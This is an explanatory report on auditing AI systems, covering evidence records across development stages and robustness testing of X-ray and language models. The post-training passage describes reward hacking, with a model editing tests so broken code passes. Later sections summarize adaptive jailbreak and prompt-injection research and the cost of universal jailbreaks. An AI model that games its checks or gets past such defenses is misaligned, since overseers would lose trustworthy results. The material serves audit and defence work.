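Few teams have tried such procedures on real AI systems, and the trials so far are small. Benbouzid and colleagues audited two systems from members of their own research consortium. One system recommends settings for a complex safety component, and an engineer picks a setting from a ranked list. The auditors worked with the product's owner, the lead developer and the lead interface designer. They found that the interface did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody logged which ones the engineers chose, so the company could not know whether the engineers relied too much on the system. The auditors recommended logging the choices and running an experiment with the list shuffled, to see whether engineers would miss better settings further down. They also asked the developers to document what performance would be acceptable in different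 circumstances.

These recommendations are specific and useful, but Benbouzid and colleagues do not report whether the company followed them or whether the engineers actually relied too much on the list.

The other system was the computer vision of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. It analyzes the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The project was at an early stage, and the team had not yet produced enough records about its data and models for a full audit. The calibration system was almost ready for the market, and by then some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early and first check whether a system is auditable. They also propose reporting "audit coverage", which is how many of the development steps the auditor examined.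 This is helpful, but a step counts as covered whether the auditor repeated the work or only read a document about it.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also found that information disappears as staff leave. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they want to help organizations improve throughout development. In the first of their method's four steps, the assessor identifies the people in each role, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities. The assessor then interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. Next, the assessor rates both the process and its outcomes at each stage of development as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means that the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate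 the system.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a large company's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. The company had already abandoned its tool. According to the interviews, it had built the tool partly to show it was doing something with AI, and hadn't properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use it. At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

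These interviews uncovered real problems, but in both trials Kim and colleagues relied on them entirely and collected no data, performance results or documents from the systems. The PCAOB does not accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Kim and colleagues also left the half of their method that rates outcomes largely untested.

They also gave a ten-minute presentation to each of six experts, recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and then interviewed them. Most considered the method comprehensive and expected it to be usable. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organization they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomized study that follows organizations over time.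 A quicker test would be to plant known errors in a project's code and records and count how many the auditors find.

Developers can avoid losing evidence by collecting it automatically during development. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a certification scheme they developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. They derived objectives and ways of meeting them, called means of compliance, from 38 laws, standards and other documents. The scheme now has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. One objective is to define how to measure the system's performance. To meet it, the developer has to choose measures for each task, specify the expected results and justify the choice.

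Forster and colleagues keep the objectives in Jira, a common program for managing projects, which links each one to its means of compliance and shows its approval status. They also built a pipeline that retrains and tests the model whenever someone changes its code or data, and stores the results with the corresponding version. An auditor who arrives at the end of a project could therefore still look up how an earlier version performed. They identified 95 technical methods for assessing models and selected 50 for testing, based on factors such as relevance and how much computing they need.

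They tested the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They believe this shows the workflow is effective, but they do not report how many objectives either system met or what faults the tests found. The trial therefore shows only that people can run the workflow on real systems.

Much of the scheme still depends on human judgment. A program can check that a developer has chosen a performance measure, but not whether the justification for it makes sense. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the 139 objectives, and Forster and colleagues say it is difficult to automate. When someone at the company marks an objective as complete in Jira, the auditor has to verify that it is.

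## What evidence should each stage of development leave?

An auditor can only inspect records that the developers kept, so developers need to know which ones to keep before they start. Gomez and colleagues offer frontier developers a table of evidence for each phase of a model's life, from governance to monitoring after release, and pair each type of record with a test an auditor could run on it. They call the table illustrative, and it is a proposal rather than tested practice. It is still a good base for an inventory, because auditors need to know what to do with the records they receive.

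*capAI*, a March 2022 procedure for assessing AI systems under the EU's draft AI Act, has a longer list, with 40 items in its internal review: nine for design, 11 for development, 11 for evaluation, seven for operation and two for retirement. Each item lists who should answer it, and most also list the information that should support the answer. The project manager, who leads the development, answers 15 of the items and the data scientist only six. The supporting information is often just a "short description". To an auditor, a project manager's short description of a test is more like an interview answer than a record of the test.

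Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalog the evidence that AI projects leave behind even if no one meant to document anything. The catalog is for forensic investigators, who have to work with whatever they find after a suspected crime. It is based on the steps in 20 published models of the AI life cycle, and includes payments for rented computers and the traces that programs leave in an operating system. An auditor can use this evidence to check the official records.

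### What auditors could do in 2022

Three years before Gomez and colleagues published their table, it was unclear whether auditors had usable methods. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the technical inspection association TÜV-Verband and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI held a workshop on the question in October 2021. The resulting white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), scores each combination of life cycle stage and criterion from 0 to 10 for how auditable it was. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because auditors could largely adapt existing methods. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and Berghoff and colleagues expected no breakthrough soon.

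They based the scores on experience and intuition and warned readers not to overrate them. They took the best score from any of the workshop's ten talks, so the matrix shows the best that was possible rather than what was usual. A year later, BSI (2023) still told a conference that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were not practical enough.

Gomez and colleagues' table is more concrete, but nobody can test a model on every input, even with complete records. The white paper also excluded human oversight, so it has no scores for intervenability.

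### Stages and criteria

The table below lists the main evidence for each criterion by stage.

| Stage | Robustness | Transparency | Intervenability | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and governance | Conditions the model must handle; acceptance thresholds | Who needs which information | Who may stop a release or switch the model off, and how fast | Dated requirements; minutes; cases where a rule changed a decision |
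| Data | Number of examples for each condition; filtering logs | Sources; labeling instructions | A way to find and remove bad data | Dataset versions; check for overlap between training and test data |
| Training | Intermediate results for each condition | Configurations; change logs | Earlier checkpoints to return to | Approvals dated before each run; a list of all runs |
| Evaluation | Results for each condition, including failures; raw red-team logs | Known weaknesses | Timed tests of the off switch | Test plan dated before the results |
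| Release | Limits on use that match the tested conditions | Instructions sent to customers | A plan for going back to the previous version | Sign-off that names the checkpoint; exceptions granted |
| Operation | Error rates over time and for each condition | Notices to users about problems | Times and results of real interventions | Incident reports and the changes that followed |

Every stage of development should leave evidence of robustness. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev, 2024) collects 34 techniques for trustworthy AI from 39 articles and sorts them into four phases, from preparing the data to running the finished model. All four phases include techniques for robustness. An auditor who looks only at the final test results will therefore miss much of what the developers did, or failed to do, to make the model robust.

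Published lists are less helpful on intervenability. The seven qualities that Singer and colleagues consider do not include human intervention, and none of the 40 items in *capAI* explicitly covers whether someone can stop the system in time. A company could therefore keep every record on such a list and still have no evidence that its off switch works.

### Requirements and governance

Development should begin with a written statement of the model's intended use, the conditions it must handle and its acceptance thresholds. Frontier developers may also set risk thresholds, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone carry out a cyberattack.

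The dates of these documents matter as much as their contents. Under *capAI*, a company sets its success criteria before it develops any software. The audit catalog of the inspection company TÜV Austria, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), leaves more room for changes. The developer derives its first thresholds from the business case and any legal obligations, then refines them through a risk analysis. A threshold may therefore change for a good reason, and the auditor has to find out why it changed.

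Suppose the X-ray company originally required the model to place 92% of urgent scans in the top tenth of the queue. The model scored 91% on its first test, and two days later the company lowered the threshold to 90%. The auditor can discover this by comparing the version history of the requirements with the date of the test. If the minutes contain no reason for the change, the company probably lowered the threshold so that the model would pass.

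Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which a developer's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If there are none, the rules may have no force, or no model may ever have come close to a limit. To tell which, the auditor can read what the committee decided about the models that came closest.

The auditor should also read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to see whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. If, for example, a committee approved 12 releases in a year and its minutes contain no questions or objections, the real discussion probably happened elsewhere, such as in private messages.

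Governance documents are weak evidence on their own because they mostly describe what a company intends to do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-response policies before its 2017 data breach but still failed to fix known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited.

### Data

For each dataset, the auditor needs to know where it came from, what the developers did to it and which version went into which model. At the X-ray company, the auditor could pick, say, 50 training scans and trace each one back to the hospital that supplied it, which can uncover scans of unknown origin. The auditor could also pick 50 scans from the hospitals' delivery lists and look for them in the training set, which can uncover scans that disappeared on the way.

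Developers may have good reason to remove scans, since some are unusable, but they should log each filtering rule and how much it removed. For frontier models, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that the filters removed known categories of harmful content. At the X-ray company, a filter is more likely to do damage by removing too much. For example, if a rule against blurry images removed 2% of the scans from fixed machines but 30% of those from portable ones (invented numbers), the training data would include too few patients who were too ill to move. An auditor would miss this if the log recorded only the total.

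The labeling instructions define which scans count as urgent. An auditor can give the instructions and a sample of scans to another radiologist and compare the answers with the original labels. Large differences suggest that the instructions are vague or that the original radiologists didn't follow them. If the company changed its definition of "urgent" halfway through and didn't keep the earlier version, the training data may contain two incompatible sets of labels that nobody can separate. Staeves and colleagues point out that when a company uses an outside service for this kind of work, the service may still have some of the records.

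The auditor should also check whether the training and test data overlap. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known failure in a 2017 project that trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The developers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation, so many patients ended up in both sets. The model memorized features of individual patients, which inflated its score. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the model performed worse.

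This kind of overlap is hard to avoid with a random split of images. If each image has an 80% chance of going into the training set, a patient with four images ends up in both sets with a probability of

1 − 0.8^4 − 0.2^4 ≈ 0.59.

To find such patients, the auditor compares the patient codes in the two sets. This works only if the X-ray company replaced the patients' names with codes. If it deleted the names instead, the auditor can search for duplicate images but may not recognize two different scans of the same person. Schweighofer and colleagues add that even the development team should be unable to inspect the test data. The auditor can check this in the access logs.

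### Training

Each training run should leave a configuration that records the settings and the versions of the code and data, a log of the run, and some checkpoints. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching the change logs for unauthorized or undocumented changes that could have introduced a vulnerability or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). They also suggest that the auditor verify that the model in use is identical to the one that passed the safety tests.

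Old checkpoints help show when a problem began. Suppose the released X-ray model misses small collapsed lungs, and tests show that checkpoint 8 detects them but checkpoint 12 does not. The auditor can then look for what changed between the two. If the company kept only the final checkpoint, it may have to repeat the training to find out when the problem began. When a developer has adapted someone else's model, the original is also worth keeping, because comparing the two shows what the further training changed.

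Some developers also test for bias during training. Gomez and colleagues recommend checking whether the team dealt with any early signs of unfairness before release. If an intermediate report shows that the X-ray model does worse on women's scans and no later report mentions it, the team may have fixed the problem or just stopped measuring it.

The auditor needs a list of all training runs, including those that crashed or produced poor models. The auditor can check this list against the company's records of rented computers, which Staeves and colleagues include in their catalog. If the X-ray company reports 40 training runs but paid for enough computing time for 55 (invented numbers), the difference may be harmless experiments, or it may include models that failed their tests and that the company chose not to report.

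### Post-training of language models

Post-training a language model leaves additional evidence. Developers typically give the model examples of good answers, then score its attempts at many tasks. The training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, called a reward signal, can come from human raters, another AI model or a program that checks, for instance, whether the model's code passes a set of tests. The setting in which the model attempts a task, such as a simulated computer with files and tools, is called a training environment.

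Gomez and colleagues' table has no row for post-training data, reward signals or training environments. This is a serious gap for frontier models, because post-training strongly influences what they refuse to do and how they behave as agents. An auditor could ask for the training examples, the instructions to raters, every version of the scoring program, the environments' code and a random sample of the model's attempts with their scores.

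The auditor can test for cheating by reading some of the highest-scoring attempts. A model that is supposed to repair a program may instead edit the tests so that the broken program passes. If the scoring program doesn't detect this, training will reinforce the trick, and scores will rise just as they would if the model were learning to write better code. The auditor can also rerun the stored scoring program on some old attempts. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones by more than the program's normal variation, someone may have changed the program without logging it.

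Developers have to save these attempts during the run, because the same model may not behave the same way again. Saving all of them may be impractical, but a random sample, unlike a hand-picked set of good examples, is enough for many purposes.

### Evaluation

The test plan should state the conditions, the measure, the acceptance threshold and how the developers will choose the test data. The choice of data is easy to overlook, but it affects what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that checks metal parts in a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red. On a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy while getting every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of both colors, 80% accuracy means that the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Without the plan, an auditor cannot tell which case applies.

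The auditor checks that the plan is older than the results, and then compares the list of evaluations that the company started with those in its report. Failed runs are important because a team that tests many models will eventually get a good result by luck. Suppose that a test has a 5% chance of passing a model that isn't good enough, and that the company tests ten such models. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

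1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A common remedy is to make each test stricter, in this case by allowing only a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass. But an auditor who doesn't know about the other nine tests cannot make this correction. Some runs will be missing for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk, and the log should include those reasons.

Frontier developers also use red teams, groups of people who deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have the raw logs of what the red team tried and how the model responded. In a summary, a company might report only that it fixed every problem found. With the logs, an auditor can test each fix, for example by rephrasing the original request, to see whether it dealt with the cause or only blocked the exact wording of the attack.

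Tests for dangerous capabilities need a different kind of check because a low score is good news for the company. The auditor has to establish that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. If they asked each question once and gave the model no tools, a low score may reflect a weak test instead of a safe model. Staeves and colleagues therefore count test procedures as evidence, separate from the results.

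### Release

The sign-off should record who approved the release, the exact checkpoint, the results they had seen and any conditions they set. A sign-off dated before the final test results suggests that the approval was a formality. If the sign-off refers only to "the new model", nobody can be sure which checkpoint the person approved.

Auditors should examine exceptions closely. In an invented example, the X-ray model reaches 90% on three of the four listed portable machines but only 86% on the fourth. The company releases it anyway, on condition that hospitals with the fourth machine turn the ranking off for scans from that machine. The auditor should look for a record of the reason for the exception, who accepted the risk and the date by which the exception ends. The auditor should then call some of the hospitals to check whether they received the instruction and whether their software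 lets them follow it.

Many exceptions suggest that the developer no longer treats the threshold as binding. Finding no exceptions is reassuring only if the auditor also finds no releases that broke the rules without an approved exception.

### Operation

After release, the company should keep its monitoring logs, complaints, records of interventions and incident reports. The *capAI* review includes plans for data drift, where the inputs gradually change, and for the decay of the model's performance. A plan only shows that the company thought about the problem, so the auditor can pick an alert from the monitoring log and see who responded, how soon and what they did. At the X-ray company, an alert that portable scans have started dropping in the queue is useless if it goes to someone who no longer works there.

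Gomez and colleagues recommend checking whether incidents led to changes in the model, the controls or the governance. An auditor can do this by following a few incidents forward. Suppose five hospitals report the same fault and each report ends with "user informed". The company is then closing cases without fixing the cause. Near misses are also worth reading because they show which controls caught a problem and which missed it. If a large number of hospitals send few or no reports, the model may be working well, or staff may not know how to report a problem.

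Developers should keep logs for longer than it usually takes to discover a problem. In an illustrative audit finding, Gomez and colleagues describe a company that followed its standard retention rule and deleted key data about an incident before anyone could investigate. If the X-ray company kept queue logs for 30 days and hospitals took six weeks to report a delayed diagnosis (invented numbers), the relevant logs would be gone before the report arrived. When a company retires a system, it should also decide what happens to the system's records, since a patient may complain about a delay long afterward.

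### Narrow classifiers and general-purpose models

A narrow classifier has one task and usually a correct answer for each input. The X-ray company can describe which scans its model is for, draw a sample of them and count the mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues require a precise statistical definition of where a system will be used, which is feasible for a model that ranks adult chest X-rays. The dataset, its labels and the test results are therefore the main evidence in an audit of such a model.

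Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. The training data is also too large to read in full, so the auditor has to test the filters and look at samples. Evidence about attacks, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and actual misuse becomes more important. Records of the company's decisions also become more important, because a test result alone rarely settles whether the model is safe to release.

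Brundage and colleagues specify such evidence for their second assurance level, "moderate." Auditors receive samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of how the company allocated computing power, and information on previous incidents. They also review release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. They can repeat some of the company's evaluations to find out whether it reported only the favorable ones. They could still miss problems in records they didn't sample, or a training run the company never disclosed.

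At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on the company's written statements, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors cannot detect a gap between what the company documents and what it does. For a narrow model, an outsider with good test data can partly make up for poor company records, but this is much harder with a general-purpose model because there is much more to test.

### Records made at the time

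Records that developers make as they work are better evidence than documents they write for the auditor. Suppose the X-ray company wrote a risk assessment in January that named portable machines as a concern, and released the model in June. The assessment is evidence that someone considered the risk in time to act on it. If the company instead wrote it in November, after the auditor asked for one, the assessment might be just as accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence of what anyone knew in June. Once people know how a project turned out, they also tend to remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were.

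Sometimes the developers have also moved on by the time of an audit. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, attempted a trial certification of EmoPy, open-source software that recognizes emotions in faces. They chose it partly because its code was public and its documentation thorough. Nobody was actively developing it anymore. Some of the original developers answered questions, but Autischer and colleagues had to get everything else from the documentation. A project with worse documentation would have been much harder to assess.

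Software can make many of these records automatically. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most teams for writing their compliance documents separately from the code, which leaves the evidence six months old when an auditor asks for it. The paper's tool runs alongside the training program. It records the software used, takes digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model, and checks the results against rules the company set beforehand. Depending on the rule, a failure is logged, triggers a warning or stops the training.

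They tried the tool on a medical imaging system and on a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 people. In the credit data, one check compared the rates of favorable outcomes for different age groups. The ratio was 0.286, well below the required 0.50, so the tool recorded the failure and opened a task to fix it. The team then adjusted the training to reduce differences between men and women, but this didn't reduce the difference between age groups, and the task stayed open. Someone writing a report for an auditor months later could easily have left out the unresolved failure.

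Auditors still need to read automatic records carefully. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818 for gender in the same data, which passes their threshold of 0.80. But they also report rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, which give a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. The figures may come from different portions of the data, but an auditor would have to ask. The tool also records a run only if a developer switches it on. Cilla Ugarte works for the company that makes the tool, so an independent trial would be useful.

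Someone could alter the records later, no matter who made them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes an "evidence bundle" to which people can add documents, but they cannot change or replace existing ones without detection. A digital fingerprint identifies the whole bundle as it stood when someone authorized the system's use. An auditor could then establish what evidence was available for that decision, though not whether it was accurate.

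Documents written later still have some value if they show when they were written. If the X-ray company finds that nobody wrote down its labeling instructions, it should ask the radiologists what they remember and record their answers under the current date. Backdating the document would do more harm than the missing record, because an auditor who noticed would have to question every other date in the company's records.

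## How is robustness audited?

A robustness audit starts from a specific claim, such as the earlier one about four portable X-ray machines. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing such a claim from auditing it. A test produces evidence of how the system behaved, and an audit judges whether that evidence is enough to support the claim.

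The conditions in a robustness claim can be natural or hostile. Natural changes include noisier X-rays, new hospital scanners and shifts in the mix of patients. For these, the auditor mainly wants to know how often the model fails. An attacker, however, looks for the change that does the most damage and needs only one that works, so a model that withstands 999 of 1,000 random changes may still be easy to break on purpose.

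A claim about attacks also needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who have the whole model, attackers who can see its score for each possible answer, and attackers who see only the final answer. At the X-ray company, an employee with a copy of the parameters is a stronger attacker than an outsider who can only submit scans. The company might reasonably decide that nobody will tamper with scans inside a hospital's own network, but it should document its reasoning for the auditor.

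### Noise, new scanners and different patients

Natural changes need a precise description too. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) simulated two kinds of noise in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*. Quantum noise occurs because X-ray photons reach the detector at random. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the random variation is √*N*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is *N*/√*N* = √*N*. This ratio is about 32 with 1,000 photons per pixel and about 16 with 250. Electronic noise comes from the detector's circuits and is equally strong in the bright and dark parts of the image.

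A company that reports only that it "tested with noise" omits the kind and amount of noise, which both affect the results. In Jiu and colleagues' tests, models that classify diseases coped better overall than models that outline the lungs. But quantum noise lowered the classification models' AUROC by 0.355 when they had to distinguish a collapsed lung from atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random case of one condition above a random case of the other. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so this drop is very large. On other tasks, electronic noise reduced performance more than quantum noise did. Jiu and colleagues set the noise levels by rule of thumb, so an auditor should ask how much noise the hospitals' portable machines produce.

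*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measured how likely a model is to classify an image correctly after a random change of a given kind and size. On images of bowel tissue, one model was right 90.7% of the time when the images were clean, but only about 66% when they were out of focus and 40% with motion blur. A larger model did better on clean images but was not consistently more robust.

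Testing a model with simulated noise cannot replace testing it on data from other hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it compared. Some drops were small, such as from 92.3% to 91.1% accuracy. But one model's specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on older trauma patients. Among 1,000 patients without the condition, that means 300 false alarms instead of 60. The share of real cases it caught barely changed, so an auditor who checked only for missed cases would not have found the problem.

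A model's performance can also differ between diseases. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a clinical trial, reports that a model detected every collapsed lung in an external set of chest X-rays but only 55% of atelectasis cases.

### A noise test with 1,000 scans

Suppose the X-ray company claims that its model correctly sorts at least 90% of scans into urgent and non-urgent when quantum noise corresponds to 250 photons per pixel. It tests the model on 1,000 scans with this much noise. The model gets 915 right, so the company reports that it passed with 91.5% (all numbers are invented).

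But another 1,000 scans would probably give a slightly different result. The auditor therefore calculates which true accuracies are compatible with the test, for example with the 95% Wilson interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed accuracy (0.915), *n* is the number of scans (1,000), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 89.6% to 93.1%. Since it includes values both below and above 90%, the test neither establishes nor refutes the claim, though 91.5% is still the best single estimate. The auditor should report that the evidence is insufficient.

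The model would have needed 919 correct answers to pass by this standard. It could also have passed with the same 91.5% accuracy on about 1,540 scans, but only if the company had planned a test of that size from the start. The company might argue that a one-sided calculation is fairer because only the lower limit matters. The model would then need 916 correct answers, and would still fail by one. When a result is this close, the choice of formula can decide whether the model passes, so the company should choose the formula before the test.

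The formula also assumes that the scans are independent. If the company made ten noisy copies of each of 100 scans, the model would tend to give the same answer for all ten copies of a scan, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

Overall accuracy can also hide failures in a small group, as in the earlier example of the blue and red metal parts, so the auditor should ask how many of the 85 errors were on urgent scans. The auditor should also ask who decided that 90% was good enough. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinical model for which the clinician specifies the required accuracy.

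### What a formal guarantee adds

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that covers every change within a stated set, whereas a test covers only the changes that someone tried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods for checking a network had not yet worked on large networks. The paper improves the guarantee for randomized smoothing, which does work on large networks because it assumes nothing about how the network is built.

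To smooth the X-ray model, the company makes many copies of a scan and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The model classifies all the copies, and the smoothed model returns the most common answer. If one answer is far more common than the others, a small change to the original scan cannot overturn it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

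R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy.
- pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.
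- R is the radius of the guarantee. To compare a change with R, one squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see with two possible answers. A change of size *d* moves every noisy copy by *d*. In the worst case, the share of copies that keep the original answer falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ). In this example, the share falls to about 75% when *d* is 0.3 and to 50% when *d* is 0.64, so the original answer loses its majority at 0.64.

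A radius of 0.64 is very small for an X-ray. On a scan of 224 × 224 pixels, a single pixel could change by 64% of the range from black to white. But if all 50,176 pixels change equally, each can change by only 0.64/224 ≈ 0.003 of that range, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades of gray. The lowest level of electronic noise in Jiu and colleagues' tests has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so its total size on such a scan is about 0.1 × 224 ≈ 22, or 35 times the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover noise at that level, nor does it cover larger changes such as a new scanner or older patients.

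Nobody can extend the radius R without knowing more about the model than pA and pB, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than R, some model with the same pA and pB would give a different smoothed answer. Researchers have worked on guarantees for regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also mentions several negative results about smoothing.

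If the X-ray company relies on such a guarantee, the auditor should check that hospitals run the smoothed model, since the guarantee doesn't apply to the original one. The company also has to estimate pA from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, it cannot claim a lower bound of 0.9, for the same reason that 915 correct scans did not establish 90% accuracy. An answer can be wrong even if it is guaranteed not to change. If the smoothed model misses a collapsed lung on the original scan, the guarantee means that the model will also miss it on every scan within the radius.

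Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44% and 12%.

### Typos and rewording in language models

For a language model, the counterpart of a noisy scan is a question with a typo or unusual wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) made such harmless changes to questions from well-known benchmarks. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and in 63% of cases a single change altered the models' ranking. The worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6 points on average and GPT-5's by about 9. Both models are now out of date, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The study also ran each test only once, so some of the measured differences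 may come from randomness in the models' answers.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger effect. It measures the gap between the share of problems a model solves in at least one wording and the share it solves in every wording. This gap averaged 74.7 percentage points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored above 93% on a set of school math problems in their original wording but solved fewer than 40% of them in every wording.

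These figures are less contradictory than they look, because solving a problem in every wording is a very strict standard. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each wording correctly, and the chances are independent, it gets all of 50 wordings right only

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

of the time. An auditor who sees a worst-case score therefore needs to know how many wordings the testers used. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the average over wordings as well as the strict score and the "at least one" score.

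### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Developers of language models try to prevent jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to help with something harmful, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of an AI agent. They often test their defenses on a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, testers study the defense and change their attacks to get around it.

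Defenses tend to do much worse in adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Results from 2026 are less extreme but show the same pattern. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that the strongest defense let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who could adapt and had ten attempts succeeded 45.0% of the time. The defense was still useful, since the same attacker succeeded 74.3% of the time against the undefended model. But advertising the 9.7% figure would have badly misled customers about the risk from adaptive attackers.

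The same paper tested an attacker who never saw the model's replies. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, this attacker succeeded on 41, compared with 11 in the fixed test and 48 for the fully adaptive attacker. Most of the increase over the fixed test therefore didn't depend on learning from the replies. This suggests that repeated attempts alone are dangerous, so a threat model should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

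*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found an average gap of 15.8 percentage points in success rates between fixed and adaptive tests of existing prompt injection defenses on two small models. The comparison used only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the success rates themselves don't apply to ordinary use.

Auditors can also estimate how much a successful attack would cost. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. Finding one cost less than $300 for two of the models. FAR.AI found none for the other two, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

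This is a good format for a robustness claim because it includes the attacker's budget. But FAR.AI calls the result for the two stronger models "not a certificate of safety", and an expert attacker might succeed on a smaller budget. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, although some models now take them longer.

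### How the developer tested

Many robustness results look good because of how the developer designed the test. Rerunning the same test would not reveal this, so the auditor also has to examine the design.

The auditor first checks that the developer set the acceptance threshold and the severity of the changes before the test. If the X-ray company tried five noise levels and chose the harshest one that the model passed, its claim may be true, but the company fitted the claim to the result. The auditor should ask for the results at all five levels.

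The developer also has to keep the test data apart from the training data. Even if the two sets contain different patients, a model trained on the same simulated noise that is used in the test may have learned to handle that noise and still fail on a real portable machine. Similarly, a developer who trains a language model to refuse a published list of attacks should not use that list to test it. The source of the data matters too. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection* reviews image classifiers with accuracies of 92% to 97%, but all those figures come from public chest X-ray collections or single-center CT data. The review warns that such scores are not equivalent to validation on patients from independent hospitals.

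If the claim covers attacks, the auditor asks whether the testers adapted them to the defense. The records should show what the testers knew, how many attempts they made and when they stopped. A developer may have a good reason for not adapting an attack, such as cost, but should disclose that reason. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this well. It uses adaptive attacks for every number it reports, and identifies the one defense for which the budget did not allow them.

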